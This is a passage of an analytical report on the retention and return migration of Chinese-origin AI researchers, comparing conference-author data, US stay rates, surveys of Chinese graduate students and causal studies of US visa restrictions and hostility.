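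*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) studied computer science publishing using preprints, submissions to another large AI conference and a database of published work. It found that growth in the number of authors explains nearly all the growth in papers. Among preprint authors who kept publishing, average output rose by more than 40 percent, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. But the average across all preprint authors hardly changed, because so many newcomers with few papers joined them.

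That pattern fits an expansion of doctoral training, since most new students start with one or two papers. It also fits a stronger incentive that drew in researchers who hadn't published before. The study covers the whole world, so it can't show whether either effect was larger in China.

### Why a Chinese doctorate is partly a decision to stay

The number of people trained in China depends partly on choices that many of them make about where to study, but the supply explanation treats it as separate from those choices. Lin Yue, the hypothetical graduate from Chengdu, might have doctoral offers from both Zhejiang and Illinois. If she chooses Zhejiang because she expects a good job at ByteDance afterwards, she adds to the number of researchers trained entirely in China, but her choice also fits the jobs explanation.

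A student may enrol at Zhejiang only because they could not get a visa to study in Illinois. Others lose their places when universities withdraw offers. *The Economist* reports that in 2025 Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links to institutions in China. Anyone who then took a place in Nanjing would look like evidence of China's growing capacity to train researchers, even though they had planned to train in the United States.

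Another student would never have applied abroad and would have gone straight into a job, but takes a doctoral place that a university in Dalian has just created. This is the only case of the three in which the new place by itself adds a researcher to the retained group. All three students look the same in Carnegie China's data because each has a first degree, a graduate school and a current institution in China.

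Foreign universities' capacity also matters. If the number of Chinese graduates who want a doctorate abroad doubles and the number of places for them stays the same, a smaller proportion can go, even with no change in preferences or visa rules. The flat number of American science and engineering doctorates makes this plausible.

Growth in training and changes in researchers' choices therefore overlap, so their effects shouldn't be added together as if they were separate. The shift toward home training accounts for 17 points of the rise in retention, but that figure doesn't explain why more people trained at home.

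Carnegie China could narrow the possibilities by using the career histories it already has to compare retention in 2022 and 2025 among graduates of the same few universities. *The Economist* found that Tsinghua graduates alone made up 4 percent of the researchers in its 2025 sample, and a similar share of Carnegie China's sample would be about 400 people. Tsinghua's graduates have long had good chances of a place abroad, so if many more of them now stay, new doctoral places in Dalian can't be the reason. If their retention rate has barely changed, and the national rate rose because graduates of other universities became more numerous, the supply explanation would look much stronger.

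Following whole graduating classes would be better still. Researchers could record where everyone who finished a computing degree at a set of Chinese universities in, say, 2016, 2019 and 2022 was one, five and ten years later. They could then include people who left research and compare people at the same stage of their careers. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* did something similar for American doctorates in science and engineering, and found that about 10 percent of graduates had left the country after five years, 20 percent after ten and 25 percent after fifteen. Sheehan and Zhuang also followed the same people over time, but their 100 researchers were already in the United States.

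Distinguishing researchers who wanted to stay from those who had no alternative would require data on where students applied, which offers they received and whether they got a visa. Records of where they went would not be enough, even if complete. If the share of students applying abroad fell, preferences or expectations probably changed. If applications held steady but fewer students received offers or visas, leaving became harder. If the number going abroad from each class stayed the same while the number of doctoral students in China grew, most of the rise in retention would come from new doctoral places in China.

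## How many of those who went to the United States have stayed there

Although more Chinese researchers are staying in China, most of those who were already in the United States have remained there. The first Talent Tracker included 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were in other countries.

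Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had kept these researchers. The six years included most of the China Initiative and the pandemic travel bans. At the end of 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 percent of what it had been before the pandemic.

### Where the 100 researchers work now

| Position in 2025 | Researchers |
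|---|---|
| American companies | 41 |
| Professors at American universities | 40 |
| Doctoral students and postdocs in the US | 6 |
| Chinese companies and universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

More than half of the 41 in American companies work for one of seven technology giants, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 founded their own companies in the United States. Many moved from a university to a company during the six years but stayed in the country.

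Only six of the 87 are still students or postdocs; the others have chosen a permanent job. China's retention rate probably counts many doctoral students who have yet to make that choice, so it is less informative about careers than this result.

Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and two founded startups. Sheehan and Zhuang don't say what the tenth does. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. When Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive suggested a job in Apple's Beijing office, according to 凤凰网's account of a Bloomberg article.

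Sheehan and Zhuang report whether people work for American institutions, not whether they live in the United States, so it isn't clear how they would have counted the move if Yang had accepted. Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, might still be one of the 87 if she had left Illinois for Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. There are probably few such cases, but the number living in the United States could be slightly lower than 87.

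### How much 100 people can show

For a sample of this size, the 95 percent range is about 79 to 92 percent for the share who stayed and 6 to 17 percent for the share who went to China. A mass return is therefore very unlikely, but as many as one in six could have gone back.

The follow-up may also have ended too early to show whether the youngest people in the group will return. People usually return seven to ten years after a doctorate, and those who were still students in 2019 had not reached that point when the follow-up ended.

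Thirteen departures in six years is about 2.3 percent of the group a year. At that pace, 29 of the 100 would leave within fifteen years. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* found that between 20 and 30 percent of people with AI-related American doctorates leave within fifteen years, and that departure rates across all the sciences have been stable for decades. The AI figure includes American citizens, who presumably leave less often than foreigners. The Chinese-origin group therefore seems at least as likely to stay as other foreign researchers.

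All 100 researchers had arrived by 2019, before Proclamation 10043. Some may have been professors who had already lived in the United States for decades. Their careers are weak evidence of how long a student who arrives in 2026 will stay.

### Official stay rates for Chinese doctorates

The older evidence covers far more people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American doctorates stayed in the country for at least five years.

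The newest official figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency. It tracks people who held temporary visas when they received an American doctorate, and its stay rate is the share of them who lived in the United States on 1 February 2023. *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) puts the rate for Chinese graduates of 2017 to 2019 at 83 percent, or about 13,150 of 15,800 people. The table also includes the ten-year rate from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) and both rates from the previous edition, NCSES (2024).

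| Chinese graduates with American doctorates | Time since degree | Still in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Class of 2015–17 | About 5 years | 88% |
| Class of 2017–19 | About 5 years | 83% |
| Class of 2010–12 | About 10 years | 81% |
| Class of 2012–14 | About 10 years | 85% |

The five-year rate fell by 5 points while the ten-year rate rose by 4, so these figures don't show a general decline. The fall among recent graduates could be an early sign of one. It could also be partly chance, since the survey samples only about a tenth of past graduates. Graduates who have left the United States are also less likely to answer the survey, so the stay rates may be too high.

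Chinese graduates' stay rate of 83 percent is still well above the 73 percent average for all foreign graduates and the 50 percent rate for South Koreans. None of these rates is specific to Chinese AI researchers. Among foreign computing and mathematics graduates of all nationalities, about 75 percent are still in the United States after five years, and about the same share after ten.

More recent evidence comes from graduates' plans, reported in NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026). The share of Chinese graduates who planned to stay in the United States fell from 82.7 percent in 2012–15 to 81.8 percent in 2016–19 and 78.7 percent in 2020–23. Over the same years, the share among all foreign graduates rose from 73.4 to 76.3 percent, so the fall among Chinese graduates does not reflect a general loss of interest in the United States.

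The number of Chinese graduates who planned to stay still increased, from about 14,900 in the first period to 18,400 in the last, because many more Chinese students earned American doctorates. The share who already had a firm job or postdoc in the United States also rose, from 49 to 60 percent. But most of the 2020–23 graduates had started their doctorates before Proclamation 10043 took effect. If fewer students have come since then, most of the resulting drop in Chinese graduates will come after 2023.

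### The Chinese share of researchers in the United States

In their Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang treat the 4-point rise in the Chinese-origin share of America's researchers as further evidence of the country's appeal. That rise depends on an uncertain 2022 baseline, but the 2025 share is more reliable. The Economist also found that about 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from America.

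This share can't replace a stay rate, because it also depends on how many people arrive and how quickly other groups grow. If 50 Chinese researchers left the United States and 60 new Chinese students arrived, the Chinese share could still rise. The increase is consistent with high retention, but also with a moderate loss of experienced people.

### Reports of researchers going back

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that more than 30 AI researchers had returned to China within a year, including Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu. Wu, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance. Yao, also known as Vinces Yao, had led work on AI agents at OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to *The Great AI Return* (2026), AI Domain News' summary of reporting by the Singapore-based website ThinkChina.

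A different Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025 for Google, another American company. Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that this Yao left partly because Anthropic executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat.

The newspaper's list of thirty well-known names in a year doesn't by itself show that returns have become more common, because it fits the rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found. If ten in 100 go to China over six years, that is about 1.7 percent a year. The 2025 conference had an estimated 3,100 Chinese-origin authors in the United States, so at that rate roughly 50 of them would go to China every year. The comparison is loose because the list probably leaves out less famous people, and some of those on it may not publish at NeurIPS.

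The rise in The Economist's return rate, from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, is stronger evidence that more researchers are returning to China. Its figures cover people who studied in any foreign country, including Britain and Singapore, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed only people in the United States. The 2019 and 2025 figures also describe different sets of authors, so the rise doesn't mean that 16 percent of the 2019 group went home.

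The two results are closer than they look. Suppose 12 of 100 foreign-trained researchers are already in China and 88 are abroad. If a tenth of the 88 return over the next six years, about 21 of the 100 will be in China. If 17 percent return, the top of Sheehan and Zhuang's range, the number is 27, almost exactly what The Economist found. This calculation ignores newcomers, many of whom have just finished their degrees and have had little time to return, so the actual return rate may have been even higher. Returns have very likely become more common among foreign-trained researchers as a whole, though nearly three-quarters of them remain outside China.

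China's education ministry counted 570,600 people who left to study abroad in 2025 and 535,600 who returned after their studies, according to 凤凰网. These totals are of little use for understanding AI researchers' choices because they cover every subject, and going home after a master's degree in London is a very different choice from leaving a research career in California.

### Departures across the sciences

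Studies of science as a whole show rising departures more clearly. Xie and colleagues, who also ran the survey in which scientists reported being afraid, used publication records to find people with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later gave an address abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent, so the number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760 a year.

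Departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began in 2018. The pandemic occurred during the same period, and departures were already rising before 2018, so the initiative can't account for all of the increase.

An earlier study looked for authors who first published in China, moved abroad and later returned, and it found more people. It counted more than 4,500 who went back from the United States in 2017, about twice as many as in 2010, Physics World reported. If Lin had published a paper at Zhejiang before going to Illinois, this method could detect her return, but Xie and colleagues' method would miss it because her first paper came from China.

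Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026) counted returnees to China among scientists who publish in highly selective chemistry, physics and life science journals. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives the annual number as 31 in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. That growth is probably exaggerated, because the method counts returnees only if they publish in these journals again from China. Publishing in them from China was much rarer in 2004, when about 4 percent of the journals' papers had an author there, than in 2022, when 27 percent did.

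These studies give the number of people who left but not the proportion. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States also grew, so departures could rise even if each person were no more likely to leave. But that growth alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in moves to China, and the fall in the five-year stay rate from about 90 to 83 percent also suggests that people became more likely to leave.

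AI may still differ from the other sciences. More than 1,000 of the people who left in 2021 were life scientists. Those in universities depend heavily on federal grants, which many scientists of Chinese descent now hesitate to apply for. An AI researcher who no longer wants to work at an American university can often go to an American company instead, as many of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 did. Pay is another reason to stay. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Silicon Valley technology companies often pay two or three times as much as Chinese ones.

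More recent counts of departures rely on named individuals. In *Coming Home*, Kim counts at least 85 scientists and engineers who left the United States for full-time jobs at Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. They included two chip designers from Apple. Such lists help identify who moved, but the increase in 2025 may partly reflect closer press attention.

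### Staying in China and returning to it

Chinese graduates first decide whether to go abroad, and those who go decide years later whether to return. The share who go abroad can change a great deal even if the share of those who later return hardly does.

For example, if 50 of 100 graduates go to the United States and five of them come back within six years, 55 of the 100 are in China. If only 30 of a later class of 100 go and three come back, 73 are in China. The return rate is one in ten for both classes, but China's retention rate rises by 18 points. In the actual data, returns from abroad increased, but they account for only about 6 points of the rise in retention since 2019.

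The two decisions can also influence each other. Lin might have gone to Illinois in 2015 because the best doctoral programmes were in the United States, although she always intended to live near her parents. A similar graduate in 2025 might stay at Zhejiang. If most of the people who lose interest in going would have come back anyway, the ones who still go are the most determined to build a life abroad. The American stay rate could then hold steady, or even rise, as fewer people arrive.

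A high stay rate is therefore not very reassuring for the United States if fewer people come. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that arrivals are already falling. Lee thinks the loss of new doctoral students "may ultimately be larger than the departures", because today's students later become postdocs and professors.

### What a few returnees can change

Returns can matter even when they are rare. By the summer of 2026, investors valued Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot, at $35 billion, and it has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Yang counts the same in a stay rate as each of the other nine who went to China, but his departure can matter to the Chinese industry whether or not any of the 87 who stayed has had a comparable effect on the American one.

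Ru and colleagues measured how more typical returnees affect their co-authors' work. They studied scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors, to separate the effect of working with a returnee from the general benefit of working with anyone abroad. A citation-based measure of a scientist's work rose by about 8 percent in the year of their first paper with a returnee. Three years later the gain was about 15 percent.

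They also found that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent gain among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. That estimate is less certain because, although the researchers adjusted for each institution's existing strength, a department that is about to improve may also be better at attracting people from abroad. The gains were largest in chemistry and physics, and the study did not cover AI.

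Lee attributes such effects to the "tacit knowledge" that researchers carry with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth studying. This knowledge could be especially valuable to a company about to spend millions on a training run, because a senior researcher from Google or OpenAI may know which approaches have already failed. But scientists can pass on some of it without moving. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* recounts that Duan Luming, then a quantum physicist at the University of Michigan, helped set up a research centre at Tsinghua University in 2010, eight years before resigning from Michigan to work at Tsinghua.

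The United States keeps some of the benefit of a researcher's work after that person leaves. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* measured this using patent citations to scientists' papers. American patent owners made about 70 percent of the citations to work that scientists published before leaving and 50 percent of the citations to their later work. The new country's share rose from 2 to only 10 percent. Patents are a poor guide to what frontier AI companies learn from each other, but Moonshot is a similar example because many American startups now build products on its openly available models.

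Returns to China are not always permanent either. Wu Yi, a former OpenAI researcher, went back in 2020 to teach at Tsinghua and left in April 2026 for Meta's Superintelligence Lab. AI Domain News attributes the move to Meta's offer and to Wu's difficulty adapting to the working environment at Tsinghua.

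## Testing the explanations against timing, other countries and surveys

Each explanation predicts when retention should have risen, in which other countries, and among whom. The table also includes the pandemic, because travel bans could have kept people in China even if jobs, visa rules and universities had stayed the same.

| Explanation | When retention should rise | Where else it should rise | Who should behave differently |
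|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI jobs in China | Mostly after 2022, with the boom in language models | Other countries with growing AI industries | Graduates of all Chinese universities |
| US restrictions on Chinese researchers | From 2020, and more with each new class | Nowhere | Mainly graduates of universities with military links |
| The pandemic | 2020 to 2022, with a partial reversal later | Almost everywhere | Students due to go abroad in those years |
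| More doctoral training in China | Whenever China's share of authors grows | Countries whose universities are expanding | Nobody, because the extra researchers would otherwise have had other careers |

### Timing

The larger rise in retention, about 20 points, came between the 2019 and 2022 conferences. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the 2022 conference had begun, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. The boom that followed may have contributed to the 12-point rise by 2025, but it can't have caused the earlier one.

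An earlier boom in China's technology industry might explain why more researchers stayed. AI job postings in China surged in 2021 and 2022, by PwC's count, and Chinese technology companies had been attracting people for years. MacroPolo (2018) described Chinese technologists going home "in droves", some of them to Beijing startups after several years at companies such as LinkedIn and Uber. The article attributed this partly to the energy of China's technology industry and partly to the annual cap on American H-1B visas. Yet a year later only 37 percent of leading Chinese-origin AI researchers were in China, so strong demand for engineers had not been enough to keep most researchers there.

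Chinese students in general had started returning even earlier. According to Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*, about 15 students returned for every 100 who left China in 2001, compared with 82 in 2019. These figures are a poor guide to AI researchers' choices, but they show a long trend toward returning that began well before the pandemic, Proclamation 10043 and ChatGPT.

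The pandemic fits the first period better than the AI boom does. In 2020, visas for Chinese students fell to 10 percent of their previous level, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). Suppose Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, graduated from Zhejiang that summer with an offer from Illinois but could not travel, so she started a doctorate in Hangzhou. She would have counted as working in China in 2022 and probably still would in 2025.

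Even on generous assumptions, this effect explains at most half of the rise in retention. Suppose that 40 of every 100 Chinese-origin authors in 2022 were doctoral students, with eight in each year of a five-year doctorate. Sixteen of them would have started in autumn 2020 or 2021. If ten of those 16 would normally have gone abroad and none could, retention would be 10 percentage points higher. The real effect was probably much smaller, since some students did travel and few people publish at NeurIPS early in a doctorate.

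Proclamation 10043 took effect in the same months as the travel bans, so timing alone can't separate their effects before 2022. An earlier Carnegie Endowment analysis of Chinese science students in the United States treated the two as simultaneous disruptions.

The predictions differ after 2022. If the pandemic had been the main obstacle, Chinese students should have come back to American universities once travel resumed. Instead, their number fell from a record 373,000 in 2019–20 to 277,000 in 2023–24, according to *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences*, an article in the Migration Policy Institute's online magazine, Migration Information Source. The estimates by field in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) imply about 266,000 a year later. Britain and Canada had more Chinese students in 2023 than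 before the pandemic. These totals include undergraduates and students of every subject, but they make it hard to attribute the second rise in retention to the pandemic.

The proclamation should have had more effect in the second period than in the first, because by the end of 2022 it had screened only students in the first two or three years of a doctorate, and by 2025 it had screened almost all doctoral students. But retention rose less in the second period. This is evidence against the proclamation as the main cause, though weak evidence because the 2019 figure is based on so few people. The measures that began in 2025 came too late to affect these figures. They have cut visas for new foreign students by about a third, according to the Hoover Institution, so the next survey will be a much better test of whether American restrictions raise China's retention rate.

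Retention and the Chinese-origin share of all authors rose by similar amounts, which favours the supply explanation. Retention rose by 20 points and then 12, and the Chinese-origin share by 18 and then 11. When someone like Lin chooses Zhejiang over Illinois, only retention rises, but a new doctoral place that turns a would-be software engineer into an author raises both. Two intervals are too few to establish a pattern, and stronger rewards for publishing could also have raised both figures. But changes in where existing researchers live can't by themselves explain why the Chinese-origin share grew so quickly.

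### Other countries

Researchers from other countries also moved less, which suggests that American restrictions on Chinese researchers were not the main cause. MacroPolo found that 42 percent of all the researchers in its 2022 sample worked outside their home country, down 13 points from 2019.

That total includes Chinese-origin researchers. Among everyone else, the share abroad fell from about 52 percent in 2019 to about 41 percent in 2022. In 2019, Chinese-origin researchers were 29 percent of the sample and 63 percent of them were abroad, which accounts for about 18 of the 55 percentage points. The other 37 points came from the remaining 71 percent of the sample, so about 52 percent of those researchers were abroad. The 2022 figure comes from the same subtraction.

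| Working outside their country of origin | 2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 55% | 42% | −13 points |
| Chinese-origin researchers | 63% | 43% | −20 points |
| Everyone else (calculated) | 52% | 41% | −11 points |

About half of China's first rise in retention could therefore reflect a wider fall in mobility. This estimate is rough because each sample included fewer than 500 people from outside China. The fall in mobility among them could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points, even if co-authors' locations are independent of one another.

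In 2019 nearly all of India's leading AI researchers worked abroad, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. The share working at home rose about as much as China's, even though the United States has no equivalent of Proclamation 10043 for Indians. However, India supplies far fewer authors than China, so a handful of people could change its rate noticeably.

AI researchers were also unusually mobile to begin with. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) followed 97,308 people in many fields who started their research careers in India, and 72 percent of them never moved abroad. Of those who did, 27 percent had returned, close to the 28 percent The Economist found among foreign-trained Chinese AI researchers. This suggests that China's current rate of return is not exceptional. The Indian figures cover a long period, so they can't show whether researchers there have become less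 likely to leave.

South Korea kept 77 percent of its researchers in 2025, more than China did, even though the United States had no comparable restrictions on Korean students. High retention therefore doesn't require such restrictions, but one year's rate isn't enough to identify its cause. KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, has risen twelve places since 2022 to become the third-largest source of top AI researchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment study, which is consistent with an explanation based on training at home. Koreans who earn American doctorates are also much more likely to leave the United States than Chinese graduates are, so returning researchers probably contribute more to South Korea's retention rate than to China's.

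The 2025 counts are too incomplete to show whether mobility kept falling. Between 30 and 49 percent of the 10,280 researchers worked outside their country of origin, depending on how many of those in places such as Britain and Singapore were foreigners. The 2022 figure was 42 percent, so the share could have risen or fallen since then.

About 3,000 of the researchers in the 2025 sample took their first degree in neither China nor the United States, and about 35 percent of them worked in the United States. The equivalent share in 2022 was about 41 percent, estimated from Carnegie China's figures by assuming that the United States kept nine-tenths of its own researchers then, roughly as it does now. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States fell more over the same three years, from 32 to 21 percent.

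The United States therefore lost ground among other foreign researchers too, though less than among Chinese ones. If the Chinese-origin share had fallen at the same proportional rate as the share for other foreigners, it would have dropped from 32 to about 27 percent. By this estimate, a wider shift away from the United States accounts for about 5 points of the 11-point drop. That estimate would be between 2 and 7 points if the United States had kept 85 or 95 percent of its own researchers in 2022 instead of 90.

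The fall in mobility itself needs an explanation. The pandemic is an obvious common cause before 2022. Since then, AI industries and doctoral programmes have grown in many countries, giving researchers more reason to stay in their own countries. American immigration policy could also have discouraged people worldwide from moving to the United States, but Proclamation 10043 could have affected only Chinese nationals.

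### Studies that try to isolate a cause

The most careful study of American hostility as a cause is by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They used the careers that 129,223 science and engineering students had posted on ORCID, the registry of scientists. All of the students had started doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and software inferred from their names which of them were ethnically Chinese. The study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

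effect = (change among Chinese students after 2016) − (change among other students after 2016)

The subtraction removes anything that made American doctorates more or less attractive to everybody. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did before 2016. Flynn and colleagues chose 2016 because anti-Chinese rhetoric rose sharply during that year's presidential campaign.

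They found that Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. About 24 percent of everyone in the data did so, so this was a relative fall of 15 percent. The fall was 5.7 points among Chinese students from the top tenth of universities, which probably supply many NeurIPS authors. Chinese graduates of American institutions also became 3.6 points less likely to take their first job in the United States. Of all graduates, 85 percent took their first job there.

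However, most of the students who avoided the United States did not stay in China. The share going to other English-speaking countries, including Britain, rose by 2.2 points, and Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment in China. This seriously weakens the idea that American hostility explains China's higher retention. In 2019, 56 of every 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers were in the United States. A 15 percent cut would have removed about eight of them. If five of those had gone to other English-speaking countries, at most three would have stayed in China, but retention has risen by 32 points since 2019.

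The Talent Tracker offers some support for this pattern. The share of Chinese-origin researchers in third countries rose from 7 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, but has since fallen to 10 percent.

Flynn and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a hostile atmosphere. The fall started before the China Initiative and the main visa restrictions, and earlier research found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students in that period. Chinese applications and enrolments also fell more at universities in states that lean Republican, although visa rules are the same in every state. If Flynn and colleagues are right, repealing Proclamation 10043 would remove only part of the problem.

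Hostility has not stopped American computer science departments from hiring professors of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 of these professors and found that about half had started after 2018, when the China Initiative began. The study counts only current professors, so it overrepresents recent hires. Many of them probably came to the United States as students long before they were hired.

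The biggest limitation of Flynn and colleagues' work is that their data end in 2019, before the proclamation, the pandemic and nearly all of the rise in retention. The data also cover only people who chose to post their careers on ORCID. These people tend to publish more, though this makes them more like NeurIPS authors. The software can't distinguish between a student from Chengdu and one whose family has lived in Singapore for generations. The method also measures a relative change, so the estimate would be too high if American doctorates became more attractive to other foreign students for unrelated reasons.

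A direct test of Proclamation 10043's effect would compare the share of graduates going to the United States from the Harbin Institute of Technology with the share from an equally selective civilian university. If the proclamation matters, the share should have fallen much further at Harbin after June 2020. If better Chinese jobs matter more, it should have fallen by similar amounts at both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI, though Carnegie China's data include each author's undergraduate university and would allow a rough version.

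The evidence on the proclamation's reach is mixed. CSET forecast that it could block thousands of students a year, assuming that officers would treat every scientific field as sensitive. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, told The PIE News that it understood only a small number of graduate students were affected. One was in the fifth year of a doctorate on AI in transportation when she visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return, and had to continue remotely.

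There is also causal evidence on the supply explanation. China began rapidly expanding its universities in 1999, and annual enrolment grew from just over 1 million in 1998 to nearly 9.6 million in 2020, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions in *How China's College Boom Expanded Graduate Programs, Enrollment, and Employment for Americans*. The brief summarizes a study by Ruixue Jia and three colleagues, who used differences in how much the expansion affected cities and fields to estimate that a 10 percent increase in Chinese college admissions led to a 4 percent increase in Chinese graduate students in the United States.

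The number going to America therefore rose, but more slowly than the number of Chinese graduates. If the same relationship held while the number of graduates doubled, about a third more people would go, but the proportion going would fall by about a third. That alone would raise retention. The estimate covers 2003 to 2015 and includes master's students in every subject. Many of the extra graduates probably came from less selective universities, so the effect may be weaker among people good enough to publish at NeurIPS.

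### What Chinese students in America plan to do

*Study of Chinese Graduate Students in the United States* (Himelfarb, Esipova and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,252 students in early 2024 about their plans after graduation. Four-fifths were doctoral students, and about nine in ten were in the natural or applied sciences. Forty-three percent planned to stay in the United States, 40 percent planned to return to China, and 17 percent did not know.

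The team collected names and email addresses from university websites, used software to pick out Chinese names, and invited those students to take part. It also recruited on WeChat, Telegram and Facebook. The study gives a margin of error of 3 points, which assumes a random sample, but people who respond to social media invitations are not a random sample. Its response rate of 63 percent is surprisingly high for unsolicited emails.

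Kim called the even split "a striking reversal" from a stay rate of 87 percent a decade earlier. But the survey recorded students' plans, while an early version of *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) gives 87 percent as the share of Chinese doctoral graduates who had stayed. Actual stay rates changed much less. Simon puts the five-year rate at 85 to 95 percent from the early 2000s to the late 2010s, before it slipped to 83 percent.

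Students' plans and actual moves differ partly because those who plan to return may intend to do so years later. Of the students who planned to go back to China, 68 percent intended to use Optional Practical Training first, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States for one year, or three in science and engineering. Twenty-four percent hoped for an H-1B visa, which usually allows up to six years. If a student planned to work in California until 2030 and then move to Hangzhou, the survey would count her among the 40 percent who planned to return, but she would still be in the United States five years after graduating.

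This largely reconciles the survey with official figures. About 70 percent of respondents would be in the United States soon after graduation, counting those who planned to stay and the 68 percent of planned returnees who wanted practical training. If half of the undecided also stayed at first, the share would be about 79 percent, almost exactly the proportion of Chinese doctoral graduates from 2020 to 2023 who told the American government that they planned to stay.

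Many students who want to stay abroad can't find an employer or get a work visa. The China Data Lab, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, surveyed former Chinese students and found that more of them had tried to stay and failed, especially undergraduates. These students go home because they couldn't stay, though Chinese companies may later count them as people they attracted.

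The reasons people gave don't clearly favour either jobs or obstacles. Respondents could name up to three, so the shares overlap.

| Reason for planning to return to China | Share of planned returnees |
|---|---|
| To be with family | 41% |
| Good economic prospects in China | 23% |
| Strong social network in China | 21% |
| Discrimination against Chinese people in the US | 21% |
| Political stability in China | 16% |
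| Good career prospects in China | 15% |
| Unable to get permanent status in the US | 15% |
| Chinese policies to attract talent | 2% |

Family is the most common reason, though it was presumably just as strong before retention rose. Hardly anyone named China's recruitment policies, yet 93 percent of all respondents agreed that financial support for returnees and their families would encourage them to go back. People readily approve of a hypothetical payment, so the reasons they named are probably better evidence of what influences them now.

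Migration Information Source emphasized that students who reported discrimination on campus were 4.6 times more likely to plan to return. Discrimination may well have changed some people's plans, but in the same analysis, students who had felt pressed to give opinions on Chinese affairs were 8.6 times more likely to plan to stay. Such pressure seems very unlikely to make people want to stay, so these figures probably reflect differences between the students as well as the effects of their experiences.

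The survey also missed everyone who had never left China, although those people are central to the rise in retention.

### Which explanations the tests favour

The boom after ChatGPT came too late to have caused the first rise in retention. The timing gives some support to growth in Chinese training as an explanation, because training kept pace with retention in both periods. For the period before 2022, timing can't separate the effect of the proclamation from that of the pandemic.

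The comparison with other countries most weakens explanations that apply only to China. After the wider fall in mobility is accounted for, causes specific to Chinese researchers could explain about 9 of the 20 points in the first period and about 6 of the 11 points that the United States lost in the second. Better jobs, more training and American restrictions could all have contributed to what remains.

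Flynn and colleagues provide good evidence that hostility kept Chinese students out of American doctoral programmes, but through 2019 most of those students went to other English-speaking countries instead. Jia and colleagues' estimate supports the supply explanation, though it may not apply to top researchers. Neither South Korea's high retention nor the survey of students' plans shows why China's retention rate rose.

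## Whether conference authors represent the people who build leading models

The retention rate describes people who publish at NeurIPS. In the Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang defend that choice by arguing that these researchers are the most likely to "take the technology to new frontiers". But the companies with the best models publish little about how they made them, and researchers who don't publish can't be in the sample. If Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, finished her doctorate in Illinois and joined OpenAI, she might never write another conference paper. She would then drop out of the count of Chinese-origin researchers abroad, and China's retention rate would rise slightly even though she still lived in the United States.

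Chinese commentators have made a broader version of this objection. When a chart of NeurIPS first authors spread online in China in summer 2026, many people took it as proof that China had overtaken the United States in AI. 席春迎 (2026) replied in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* that the chart showed a real trend in research but could not measure a country's overall strength in AI.

### How much the leading companies publish

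OpenAI and Anthropic publish very little. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI and, after adjusting for shared authorship, found 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, compared with 969 from Google, including Google DeepMind. Other researchers cite the OpenAI and Anthropic papers heavily, so the low counts don't mean the work is weak. The study also found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

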